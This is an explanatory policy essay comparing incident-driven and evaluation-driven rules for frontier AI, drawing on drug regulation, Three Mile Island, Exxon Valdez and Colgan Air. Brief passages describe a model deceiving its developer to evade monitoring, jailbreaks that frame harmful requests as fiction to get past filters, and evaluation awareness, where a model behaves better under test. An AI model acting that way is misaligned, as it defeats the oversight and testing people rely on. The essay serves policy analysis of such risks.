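# Incident-driven and evaluation-driven rules for frontier AI

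## Two ways to make a rule, and how to judge whether it tracks risk

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments that write rules for them can draw on two sources of evidence about danger. One is public failure, such as a death linked to a chatbot or a wave of fake sexual images. The other is systematic testing, in which developers or government laboratories check a model for dangerous abilities before its public release. The two sources often reveal different hazards, so it matters which one a rule is based on. Regulators of medicines, nuclear power, shipping and air travel faced the question decades ago of whether rules that follow failures or rules that follow tests track real risk more closely.

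For AI, both sources are still weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. The report also says that systematic data on harms remain limited for most risks. It therefore describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may impose useless rules if they act before the evidence is strong, or let serious harm happen if they wait.

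### The vocabulary

Which AI models count as "frontier" changes as newer ones are released. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written for the state's governor, listed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 among the frontier models of March 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all three. This makes the term hard to define in a statute. California's *SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

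An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or plainly fails. If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose and a patient takes it, that is an incident. If a nurse notices the mistake before the patient takes the dose, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Official definitions disagree about whether near misses count. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury or property damage, and "AI hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to such harm (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this wording with several others, and the differences have practical effects. Suppose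 a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, and nobody is hurt. Under the European Union's AI Act this is not a "serious incident", because that definition rests mainly on realised harm. Under the OECD's wording it is at most a hazard. In California the developer must report it if it happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that accepts "near harm" events, might well list it.

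Pre-deployment evaluation is systematic testing of a model before release for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour or weak safeguards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In an uplift study, a common design, testers give one group a task and access to the model, give another the same task and only the internet, and measure how much further the first group gets.

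Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. One example is a filter that blocks requests for nerve-agent recipes. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, as when a tester spends a week looking for wordings that get past that filter. A wording that succeeds, perhaps by presenting the request as dialogue in a novel, is a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across many harmful requests.

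The term "focusing event" comes from political science and means a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses the political scientist Thomas Birkland's 1997 definition of a potential focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill is a standard example. DeLeo and colleagues contrast focusing events with indicators, the statistics through which slower problems, such as many epidemics, become known. Much AI harm could reach lawmakers only through indicators. For example, voice-cloning fraud could rise steadily without any single event that brings it to everyone's attention.

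### Incident-driven and evaluation-driven rules

The timing and content of an incident-driven rule come mainly from one or a few salient failures. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 fits this definition at least in its timing. According to DeLeo and colleagues, Congress passed it after the Exxon Valdez spill ended a long legislative deadlock.

An evaluation-driven rule takes its trigger or its content from the results of systematic testing. A recent example is US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers of covered models can then choose to give the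 government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order creates no licence and expressly disclaims any power to require one. Still, it follows the logic of an if-then commitment, in which certain steps follow if a measured ability passes a set level, even if nobody has been harmed.

Many rules mix the two. SB 53 requires large developers to assess their models for catastrophic risk and publish summaries of the results by the time of release. It also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Whether the act covers a developer depends on the computing power used to train its model, not on evaluation results or incidents.

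A disaster can also create the political pressure for a rule while testing determines its content, which is roughly what happened with medicines. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, reports that many researchers expect stricter and more costly AI measures will likewise require harmful incidents or near misses ("warning shots"). It therefore makes sense to ask what determined each part of a rule, rather than classify whole laws as incident-driven or evaluation-driven.

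### Four questions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, summed over the different ways things can go wrong. A rule tracks risk if it matches expected harm and keeps matching it as the evidence changes. Readers can check whether a rule does this by asking four questions.

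*Target.* Does the rule address the cause of most of the expected harm, or only the form the incident took? In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, who became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The prosecution dealt with one careless student but left in place the weaknesses that had let the worm spread through a network designed for a small community of trusted users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that researchers had identified these weaknesses well before the worm, but that policymakers kept responding to individual incidents instead of making structural repairs.

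Rules based on tests can also fail to track risk. A test covers the failures its designers thought of, and Sidhu and colleagues stress that deployment can produce others. The benchmark in the executive order measures cyber abilities, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help people make pathogens would not become a covered model under it.

A rule is *proportionate* if its burden matches the expected harm. Estimates of that harm depend heavily on what the model is compared with. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. SB 53 partly adopts this approach, since its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. However, its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue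 above $500 million. Revenue is a better guide to who can afford to comply than to whose model is dangerous, and the legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future.

One test of a rule is whether it was in force before most of the harm occurred. An incident-driven rule always comes after at least one failure, but it can still pass this test if the failure was small and early. A rule can also come before any failure. The California report points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict what it would do. The years after the 1988 Morris worm were probably the easiest time to act, because the internet later passed from a military research project into commercial hands and its flaws became very hard to remove.

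One way to judge a rule is by whether it can be corrected when the evidence changes. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations will become outdated, partly because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computing power. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but a recommendation has no effect unless the legislature acts on it. The executive order leaves its threshold to officials, who can presumably change it faster, but they do so in secret. Passing many new laws does not prove that a government has learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters just send more money to existing programmes without examining whether those programmes work.

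A rule that does well on one of these questions can do worse on another. The earlier a rule comes, the less anyone knows about the harm, so the more likely it is to aim at the wrong target or be too strict or too lenient, and the more it needs a way to change. The questions are also easier to answer for old industries than for AI, because decades of deaths and accidents show the harms that drug laws and shipping rules had to address. For frontier AI, the expected harm is an estimate, so judgments about whether a rule is proportionate and well timed have to stay provisional.

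### How a record of incidents can mislead

The figures in the following two examples are illustrative. Hazard A harms one person in each of 50 events a year, so its expected harm is 50 people a year. Hazard B has a 1% chance each year of harming 100,000 people, so its expected harm is 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 people a year, twenty times as much.

Over ten years, hazard A produces 500 events, each with a victim whom a journalist can interview. Hazard B has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90) of producing none, in which case a legislature that ranks hazards by past events will put A first and leave B off the list. If B occurs even once, the record overstates its risk, showing an average of at least 10,000 victims a year when the true rate is 1,000.

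Waiting longer helps little, because it takes 69 years for the chance of having seen B even once to reach one half. Years without an event are also weak evidence that B is rarer than feared. If an official thinks B's yearly chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%, ten years without an event should shift the odds to only about 52–48 in favour of the lower figure. This calculation assumes that the hazard stays constant, but developers replace AI models within months, so a ten-year record would mostly describe systems that nobody uses any more.

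Suppose the fault behind B also has a 20% chance each year of causing a near miss. The chance of ten years with no warning then drops from 90% to about 11% (0.8¹⁰). The dispute over definitions matters because a reporting law that counts only realised harm excludes the events most likely to reveal B in time. For hazards like A, the ordinary record is adequate because five hundred events are enough to estimate a rate and to see whether a new rule has lowered it.

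### How a test can mislead

Suppose 5 of 100 new models are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

The test misses one dangerous model, which goes on sale with a clean result. It flags 13.5 models on average, of which only 4, or about 30%, are dangerous. Most alarms are false, even though the test is right about most models, because safe models greatly outnumber dangerous ones.

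The test still helps distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Any given model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before the test, and afterwards the chance is 30% if it is flagged and about 1.2% if it is cleared. Whether a regulator should block every flagged model depends on how much harm a dangerous one could do. Blocking them all holds back 9.5 safe models for every 4 dangerous ones it stops, which is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much damage as holding back a safe one. The damage would easily exceed that threshold if the model could help someone start an epidemic, but probably not if the worst it does is produce rude replies.

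Testers can block fewer safe models if they accept letting more dangerous ones through. If they run a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged models and block only those that fail both, about 77% of the blocked models are dangerous, but the number of dangerous models that get through rises from 1 to 1.8. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since two tests from the same laboratory are likely to share blind spots.

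The worst case is a test that fails specifically on dangerous models. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it would in use. If this cut the catch rate from 80% to 40%, three of the five dangerous models would pass, and a cleared model would have a 3.4% chance of being dangerous, down only slightly from 5% before the test. The number of false alarms would stay the same. Mengesha argues that false alarms erode a trigger's credibility and build political pressure to relax the standard, while false negatives let harm accumulate unseen. The error rates of real AI tests and the size of the gaps in real incident records are empirical questions.

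## Medicines: how two drug disasters led to testing before sale

A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts its evidence that the drug is safe and that it works. This kind of regulation is called premarket approval. The US system is evaluation-driven because test results decide each application, and people who want licences for AI models often cite it as a template. But Congress created it in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each after a drug disaster.

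### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 banned false claims on labels but did not require manufacturers to prove that a drug was safe or effective (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014, *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*). In 1933, 1934 and 1935, congressional committees held hearings on bills to replace it. By 1937 most of the disagreements had been settled, but the legislation was still stalled, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), an account written for the FDA's magazine.

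Sulfanilamide was an early antibacterial drug that doctors had used safely for some time as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid version. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. Massengill checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but did not test whether it was toxic, and the law did not require it to. The company shipped 240 gallons as "Elixir Sulfanilamide". A few simple animal tests would have shown the danger, Ballentine notes, and medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

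The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining supply, and they recovered all but about six gallons. Those six gallons killed roughly 18 people per gallon, so the other 234 could have killed about 4,000 more at the same rate. The FDA could not seize a drug just because it was poisonous. It seized this one for misbranding, because "elixir" implied an alcoholic solution and the product contained no alcohol, and it would have had no case if Massengill had called the product a "solution".

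President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. A company that wanted to sell a new drug now had to file an application showing that it was safe when used as the label directed. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, the company could start selling. (Accounts of the period differ: Danzon and Keuffel give 180 days, and other economists give 60.)

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, place the Act within what political scientists call the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event causes a public outcry that pushes politicians to regulate. Scholars offer this as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation to suit themselves. Much of the 1938 story fits the tragedy narrative. According to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, mothers of young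 victims wrote to Roosevelt, and women's organisations pressed for the strongest possible law. FDA's *Part II 1938 Food Drug Cosmetic Act* credits the outcry with reshaping the bill's drug provisions, and Ballentine writes that Congress added the section on new drugs to prevent a repeat of the disaster.

Review before sale probably required more than public anger. In the preliminary essay *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) attributes it to the crises of the 1930s combined with advances in pathology and pharmacology. Regulators needed a science of toxicity before they could demand toxicity tests. Carpenter also notes that a 1902 law had already created something like this review for vaccines, so the idea was not new in 1938.

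The 1938 Act does well on the four questions. Congress addressed the underlying cause, the sale of untested drugs, rather than just banning diethylene glycol from medicines. The elixir was far from the only dangerous drug. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed at the time to dinitrophenol, which was still killing and blinding people, to deaths from liver damage caused by cinchophen, and to poisonings from thyroid and radium preparations.

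Basic toxicity tests were also a modest burden compared with a hundred deaths, and companies did not have to wait indefinitely for an answer. They submitted more than 13,000 applications between 1938 and 1962, according to Oncozine's *A Therapeutic Disaster Results in Better Regulation*, which suggests that the Act did not stifle the industry. The Act came too late for the victims of dinitrophenol and the elixir, since the bill had been pending for five years, but it was in force well before the surge in new drugs in the 1950s. It also let testing standards adapt. Carpenter reports that FDA officials developed them a good deal under the 1938 statute as pharmacology and statistics improved.

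### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

The second law also began as a stalled bill and initially had little to do with safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had held hearings on the prices, advertising and doubtful efficacy of many drugs. While his proposals were pending, doctors abroad found that thalidomide, a drug for anxiety, sleeplessness and morning sickness, could stop a fetus's arms and legs from growing. It harmed more than 10,000 babies, mainly in Europe and Australia, according to the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*.

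Hooper and Henderson (2024), two critics of the later law, acknowledge that the United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, never approved the drug. The 1938 Act already gave her the power to withhold approval. The disaster still ended the deadlock, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962.

The amendments required companies to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. In practice this usually meant randomised trials in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting the drug and who was getting a placebo. The amendments also removed the deadline after which an application was approved by default, gave the FDA authority over drug advertising, and required companies to submit animal results and a trial plan before testing a new drug on people.

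The Cato article argues that the law would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster. This is largely right about proof of efficacy, because thalidomide did work as a sedative. The argument is less convincing about the rest of the law. Under the old deadline, thalidomide would have gone on sale if Kelsey had failed to act in time, and the amendments removed that danger. American patients had also been exposed to the drug without approval, as the title of Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* makes clear. The new controls on human testing addressed that gap.

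Proof of efficacy also has some bearing on safety, since a regulator cannot decide whether a side effect is worth accepting without knowing what the drug does for the patient. Carpenter finds that much of the modern system for judging efficacy was in place before the thalidomide crisis, because officials had built up methods and evidence while reviewing safety. The crisis prompted Congress to write into law a standard that came mostly from Kefauver's hearings and the FDA's practice.

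### What the 1962 amendments cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first major cost-benefit study of the amendments in 1973. He looked at new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active compound had never been on the market. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs responded, after a delay, to demand. His measures of demand included prescriptions and spending on doctors. He used this estimate to predict how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole difference between the predicted and actual numbers to the law. He estimated that the law had cut introductions from 41 a year to 16, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

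The 60% fall would have been good for consumers if the missing drugs were ineffective, so Peltzman checked this against ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association. By these ratings, fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective even before 1962, and the share was not clearly lower afterwards. He concluded that the law's net effect on consumers was like a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases. *Spotlight* (1976), in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, which was sympathetic to his findings, put the net cost in preventable sickness and death at $300–400 million a year.

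Attributing the entire gap to the law is the weak point. Five years later Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed other things that could have lowered the number of new drugs at the same time. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Better toxicology would have made testing more expensive with or without a law. Thalidomide had also frightened companies and doctors, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that companies would have investigated fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

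To separate these causes, Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with the United Kingdom. British companies worked with the same science and had experienced the thalidomide disaster more directly, but British law did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. They counted the new drugs discovered and introduced in each country per million dollars of research spending, using inflation-adjusted spending from about five years earlier.

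| | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| Fall | 5.9-fold | 2.8-fold |

If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's anyway, the amendments account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 (5.9 ÷ 2.8). A regression gave a similar result. With the underlying American decline set at the British rate of about 15% a year, the logarithm of productivity fell by an extra 0.85 after 1962, equivalent to a 2.3-fold rise in the cost of each new drug (e^0.85 ≈ 2.3). Across several versions of the model, the factor ranged from 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total rise in costs over the decade.

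This comparison is probably a better guide than Peltzman's figure, but its baseline includes only two years of British data from before 1962. It may also understate the effect of the amendments, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 and British companies that wanted to sell in America had to meet American rules. Both would have lowered British productivity.

Neither study shows whether the law did more good than harm. Peltzman considered the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two extra years of testing, as an item in Reason describes. But the answer depends heavily on how often such rare disasters occur, which can't be determined from the record.

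Later research has mostly looked at changes to the approval system. Mulligan cites work by Tomas Philipson and colleagues on the 1992 law under which drug companies pay fees to fund faster reviews. They found large gains for consumers and innovation, with minimal loss of safety. But Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that Daniel Carpenter traces flaws in the review system to that law. Mulligan's own estimates concern generic drugs, whose safety and efficacy the FDA has already accepted. He found that easier approval of generics helped consumers more through competition than it harmed them through lost innovation.

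The 1962 amendments therefore compare unfavorably with the 1938 Act. Their controls on human trials and the end of approval by default were well aimed at the thalidomide problem, but the requirement to prove efficacy addressed useless drugs, a different problem that may have been smaller than Congress believed. The amendments also imposed a heavy burden. Average review time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, and Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies, which could better afford the cost.

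Whether the amendments came in time depends on which harm is considered. They came after Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market, but before any later drug that a less careful reviewer might have approved. The rules could be corrected, but only slowly. They made drugs for rare diseases hard to justify commercially, since trial costs do not shrink with the number of patients. Congress did not address this until 1983, when the Orphan Drug Act gave such drugs seven years of market exclusivity and a 50% tax credit for clinical testing. Faster approval for some urgently needed drugs followed in 1992, thirty years after the amendments.

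### Which of the conditions AI models meet

In approval regulation, as Carpenter defines it, the regulator makes a company experiment on its product before selling it, then uses the results to decide whether the product may be sold. The essay examines what made this feasible for drugs and whether frontier AI is similar enough for it to be feasible there too. It takes no position on whether this is the best way to regulate drugs.

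A drug sold in a pharmacy contains the same molecule that patients took in the trial, so results from thousands of people can be combined. An AI model is easier to alter. Low-rank adaptation, for example, lets a user change a model's behaviour by training a small number of added parameters. A regulator then has to decide which altered versions count as new products. If every version counts, inspectors have too many models to examine properly, and if few count, dangerous versions escape review.

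Drug trials also have endpoints that doctors can measure. Liver damage shows up in blood tests, and doctors have seen enough cases to know how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter uses a standard insurance model to show what is missing for AI. Total harm up to time t is X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t), where N(t) is the number of harmful events so far and each Y is the cost of one event. To use the formula, an insurer needs to know roughly how the costs are distributed. Insurers can learn this from past hurricanes, but they have no such record for an AI-assisted epidemic, which has never happened. Past incidents are a poor substitute because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst possible, a mistake known as the Lucretius problem.

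Carpenter proposes "speculative pathology", in which people, perhaps with the help of AI models, describe in detail what could go wrong before anyone can estimate how likely it is. Early toxicologists likewise had to describe poisoning before they could count cases. Carpenter warns against using such exercises crudely, since anyone can imagine the end of the world, and imagining it does not by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

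The controlled trial can be applied only partly to AI. Much AI testing consists of red-teaming, which Carpenter compares to a bank stress test because it does not average results over a large sample. Uplift studies are closer to drug trials because they have a control group, but they measure progress on a task as a proxy for the harm that regulators care about. Drug regulators also accept proxies, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer survival, and critics dispute how well some of them predict real benefit. Researchers can at least compare tumour shrinkage with later deaths, whereas catastrophic misuse of AI has no such outcomes to compare with.

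The condition AI meets best is that a regulator can find the companies and see what they are doing. Few developers can afford to train a frontier model, and the computing power and electricity involved are hard to hide. Any of the mandatory vetting schemes proposed in 2026 would depend on this visibility, which could be lost if cheaper methods let small groups produce dangerous models. Refusing approval also achieves less than it does for drugs, because someone could steal a rejected model and run it, whereas a rejected drug usually goes unused.

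Carpenter suggests starting AI regulation with registration and reporting, finding out which harms can be counted, and adding approval requirements where they prove workable. Mistakes may be easier to reverse than in medicine, because AI does not yet have decades of institutions built around one system of rules. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also favour starting with reports of harm, because many AI risks depend on how people use a model and appear only after release. They would make reporting compulsory for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary for the rest. Duties that apply after release also need enforcement, which the FDA has struggled with. For drugs it approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies after five years.

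## Three Mile Island, Exxon Valdez and Colgan Air: what changed after each accident

Before 1938, American companies could sell drugs that nobody had tested. But reactors, oil tankers and airline pilots already needed licences or inspections before the next three accidents, so each accident exposed something the existing checks had missed. New rules followed each one within eighteen months, with very different results.

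One possible explanation is that a rule works better if independent investigators find the cause of an accident before anyone writes the rule. *Policy Shock*, a collection of case studies on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, presents standing agencies of expert investigators as a way for governments to learn from disasters. In a book chapter summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that lawmakers who act sooner may work from incomplete facts or revive pet projects.

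### Three Mile Island, 1979

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps failed at the Three Mile Island 2 reactor in Pennsylvania. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and so little radiation escaped that most later studies found no effect on health.

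President Carter appointed an independent commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, published that October, concluded that the main problems lay with people rather than equipment. In a passage quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the commission blamed poor training, unclear procedures, a badly designed control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents, as well as the operators. The operators' training had met the standards of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, but the Kemeny commission called those standards "shallow", according to Time's *Energy*.

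In one of the earlier incidents, in September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and they found the fault in time, but nobody made sure that operators at similar plants learned from it. GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed eight investigations in *Three Mile Island* (1980) and found that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time. The NRC had not thought most of them important, given its approach to licensing, which concentrated on dramatic failures such as the sudden rupture of a large pipe.

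The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island judged the NRC incapable of pursuing safety effectively and recommended restructuring it. President Carter kept five commissioners at the head of the agency but gave the chairman more power. The NRC then required better operator training, control-room reviews and emergency plans, stationed more inspectors at plants, and set up an office to study operating problems across the industry. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history written independently but with the NRC's support, ranks the accident as the most important event in the first fifty years of US nuclear regulation.

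The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its own members. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, watch how a plant's staff work. INPO grades the plant, gives the results privately to the company's chief executive, and shares lessons from faults at one plant with all the others. Companies have strong reasons to cooperate, because another meltdown anywhere could turn the public against every reactor. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

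No US commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence that the reforms worked than it sounds. US reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident and have run for about 4,500 since. At a rate of one meltdown per 500 reactor-years, nine more would have been expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 8,000 (e⁻⁹). But that rate is based on a single accident and is probably too high. If the true rate had always been one per 5,000 reactor-years, there would be a 41% chance of no further meltdowns even if the reforms had achieved nothing.

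Unplanned automatic shutdowns are a better guide to safety than accidents because they happen more often. They fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by 2000. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from about 56% of the maximum possible to about 88%. INPO and the NRC probably deserve some of the credit, although competition in electricity markets also gave owners a reason to run their plants better in the 1990s.

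Reactors finished in the 1980s often cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those finished in the early 1970s. The increase cannot all be attributed to Three Mile Island. New safety requirements forced builders to redo work on half-finished plants, but costs were already rising before the accident. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also contributed, and utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1979.

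The reforms were well aimed, since they dealt with training and the neglect of warnings rather than just the valve. It is unclear whether the burden was proportionate, because nobody knows how many meltdowns the reforms prevented or what share of costs was due to them. The reforms came too late to use the warning from Davis-Besse, but before any American reactor accident had killed members of the public. INPO's repeated inspections and its reports on minor faults also let the industry keep correcting its practices without waiting for another accident.

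### Exxon Valdez, 1989

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, blamed the accident on a tired, overworked third mate and a captain impaired by alcohol. It also blamed Exxon's shipping company for failing to provide a fit captain and a rested crew, and the Coast Guard for failing to monitor ships effectively.

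Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The Act raised the limit on a shipowner's liability from $150 to $1,200 per ton of the vessel, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Oil Spill Law to Cause Growing Tanker Problem*, and removed the limit for gross negligence. It also required new tankers to have double hulls, in which a second layer of steel separates the cargo from the sea. Most large single-hull tankers could keep using US waters until 2010, and some until 2015, as the National Academies explain.

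Tank ships spilled about 5 million gallons of oil in US waters in 1990 and less than 1 million in each of the next ten years. But a single wreck can account for most of a year's volume, so the number of spills is a steadier measure. Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, used the number of spills to separate the effects of the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 from other changes between 1976 and 2004. Both had worked for the Coast Guard, which wrote the Act's regulations.

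They assumed that λ, the expected number of spills in a year, followed this equation:

ln λ = a + b₁(oil shipped) + b₂(tankers) + b₃(average tanker size) + b₄(oil price) + d(1 from 1991, otherwise 0) + h(share of tankers with double hulls)

The coefficient d measures the effect of the parts of the Act that applied immediately, mainly greater liability and better inspections. For spills above 10,000 gallons, it was −0.993. Since e⁻⁰·⁹⁹³ ≈ 0.37, that means about 63% fewer large spills a year than the other variables would predict. The double-hull coefficient h was also negative and statistically significant in the annual data. When Homan and Steiner used quarterly data, the effect of double hulls on large spills disappeared, but the effect of the other measures remained.

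The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The model has only 29 annual observations, and d picks up anything else that changed around 1991. Spills had been falling since the 1970s. Homan and Steiner estimate that without the Act there would have been 26 large spills in 2004 instead of the actual five, but this projects a model fitted to just 15 years of data 14 years ahead.

The timing also suggests that liability at first mattered more than double hulls. Only 10% of the world's tankers had double hulls in 1994, too few to explain much of the early fall in spills. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) attributed the decline between 1991 and 1995 to several changes, including shipowners' greater awareness of what a spill could cost them, stricter port authorities and better inspections.

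Congress chose double hulls before it had a full comparison of the alternatives. The National Research Council's *Tanker Spills* (1991) compared designs by their cost per ton of oil kept out of the sea, which avoided putting a price on a clean shoreline. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1991), the study examined 17 designs and found that none was best in every kind of accident, though double hulls were among the best value.

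Double hulls are good value compared with other designs, but they may still not be worth their cost. A Coast Guard draft analysis estimated that the requirement would add about $350 million to the cost of transporting petroleum, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Study Reveals Double Hulls Will Raise Shipping Costs*. Exxon paid about $3 billion for the cleanup and civil settlements, so if the $350 million is a yearly figure, as seems likely, double hulls would have to prevent damage on that scale about once every nine years to break even. They might break even if the Exxon Valdez payments understate the true damage. But a double hull does not stop a ship from running aground, and most tanker accidents begin with human error. Homan and Steiner note that some researchers therefore thought other measures would be more cost-effective.

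The liability provisions do better on the four questions than the double-hull requirement. Liability gives owners a reason to prevent spills from any cause, and its burden falls most heavily on those who spill. Double hulls help only after a collision or grounding. Liability also took effect quickly, while double hulls took up to 25 years to phase in. That schedule lowered the cost by letting owners retire old ships gradually, but it delayed the benefit. Liability is also easier to correct, because legislators can change a dollar limit more readily than owners can rebuild a fleet.

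### Colgan Air Flight 3407, 2009

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. According to the NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* (2010), the captain reduced engine power to slow down for landing, and neither pilot noticed how quickly the speed was falling. Less than half a minute later the controls began to shake, a warning that the wings were about to stall (lose lift). The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have lowered the nose. The aircraft stalled and crashed 27 seconds after the warning.

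The best-known result of the Colgan Air crash was a rule requiring airline co-pilots, like captains, to hold a certificate that normally takes 1,500 flight hours. Co-pilots could previously start with as few as 250, but both Colgan pilots already had more than 1,500.

| | Hours when hired | Hours at the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | 618 | 3,379 |
| First officer (co-pilot) | 1,470 | 2,244 |

Members of Congress who supported the rule pointed to the first officer's hours when she was hired, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. She was only 30 hours short of the minimum. The rule would have delayed the captain's hiring for longer, but by 2009 he had more than twice the minimum hours and still reacted wrongly to the warning.

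NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022) cites the captain's weak instrument flying, the crew's failure to monitor airspeed, their chatting during the approach, and training that did not prepare pilots for an unexpected stall. None of its 46 conclusions cites the pilots' total hours as a cause. The captain had failed four official flight tests since 1991 and left two of those failures off his job application. Colgan retrained him on the parts of tests he failed at the airline but never reviewed his record as a whole.

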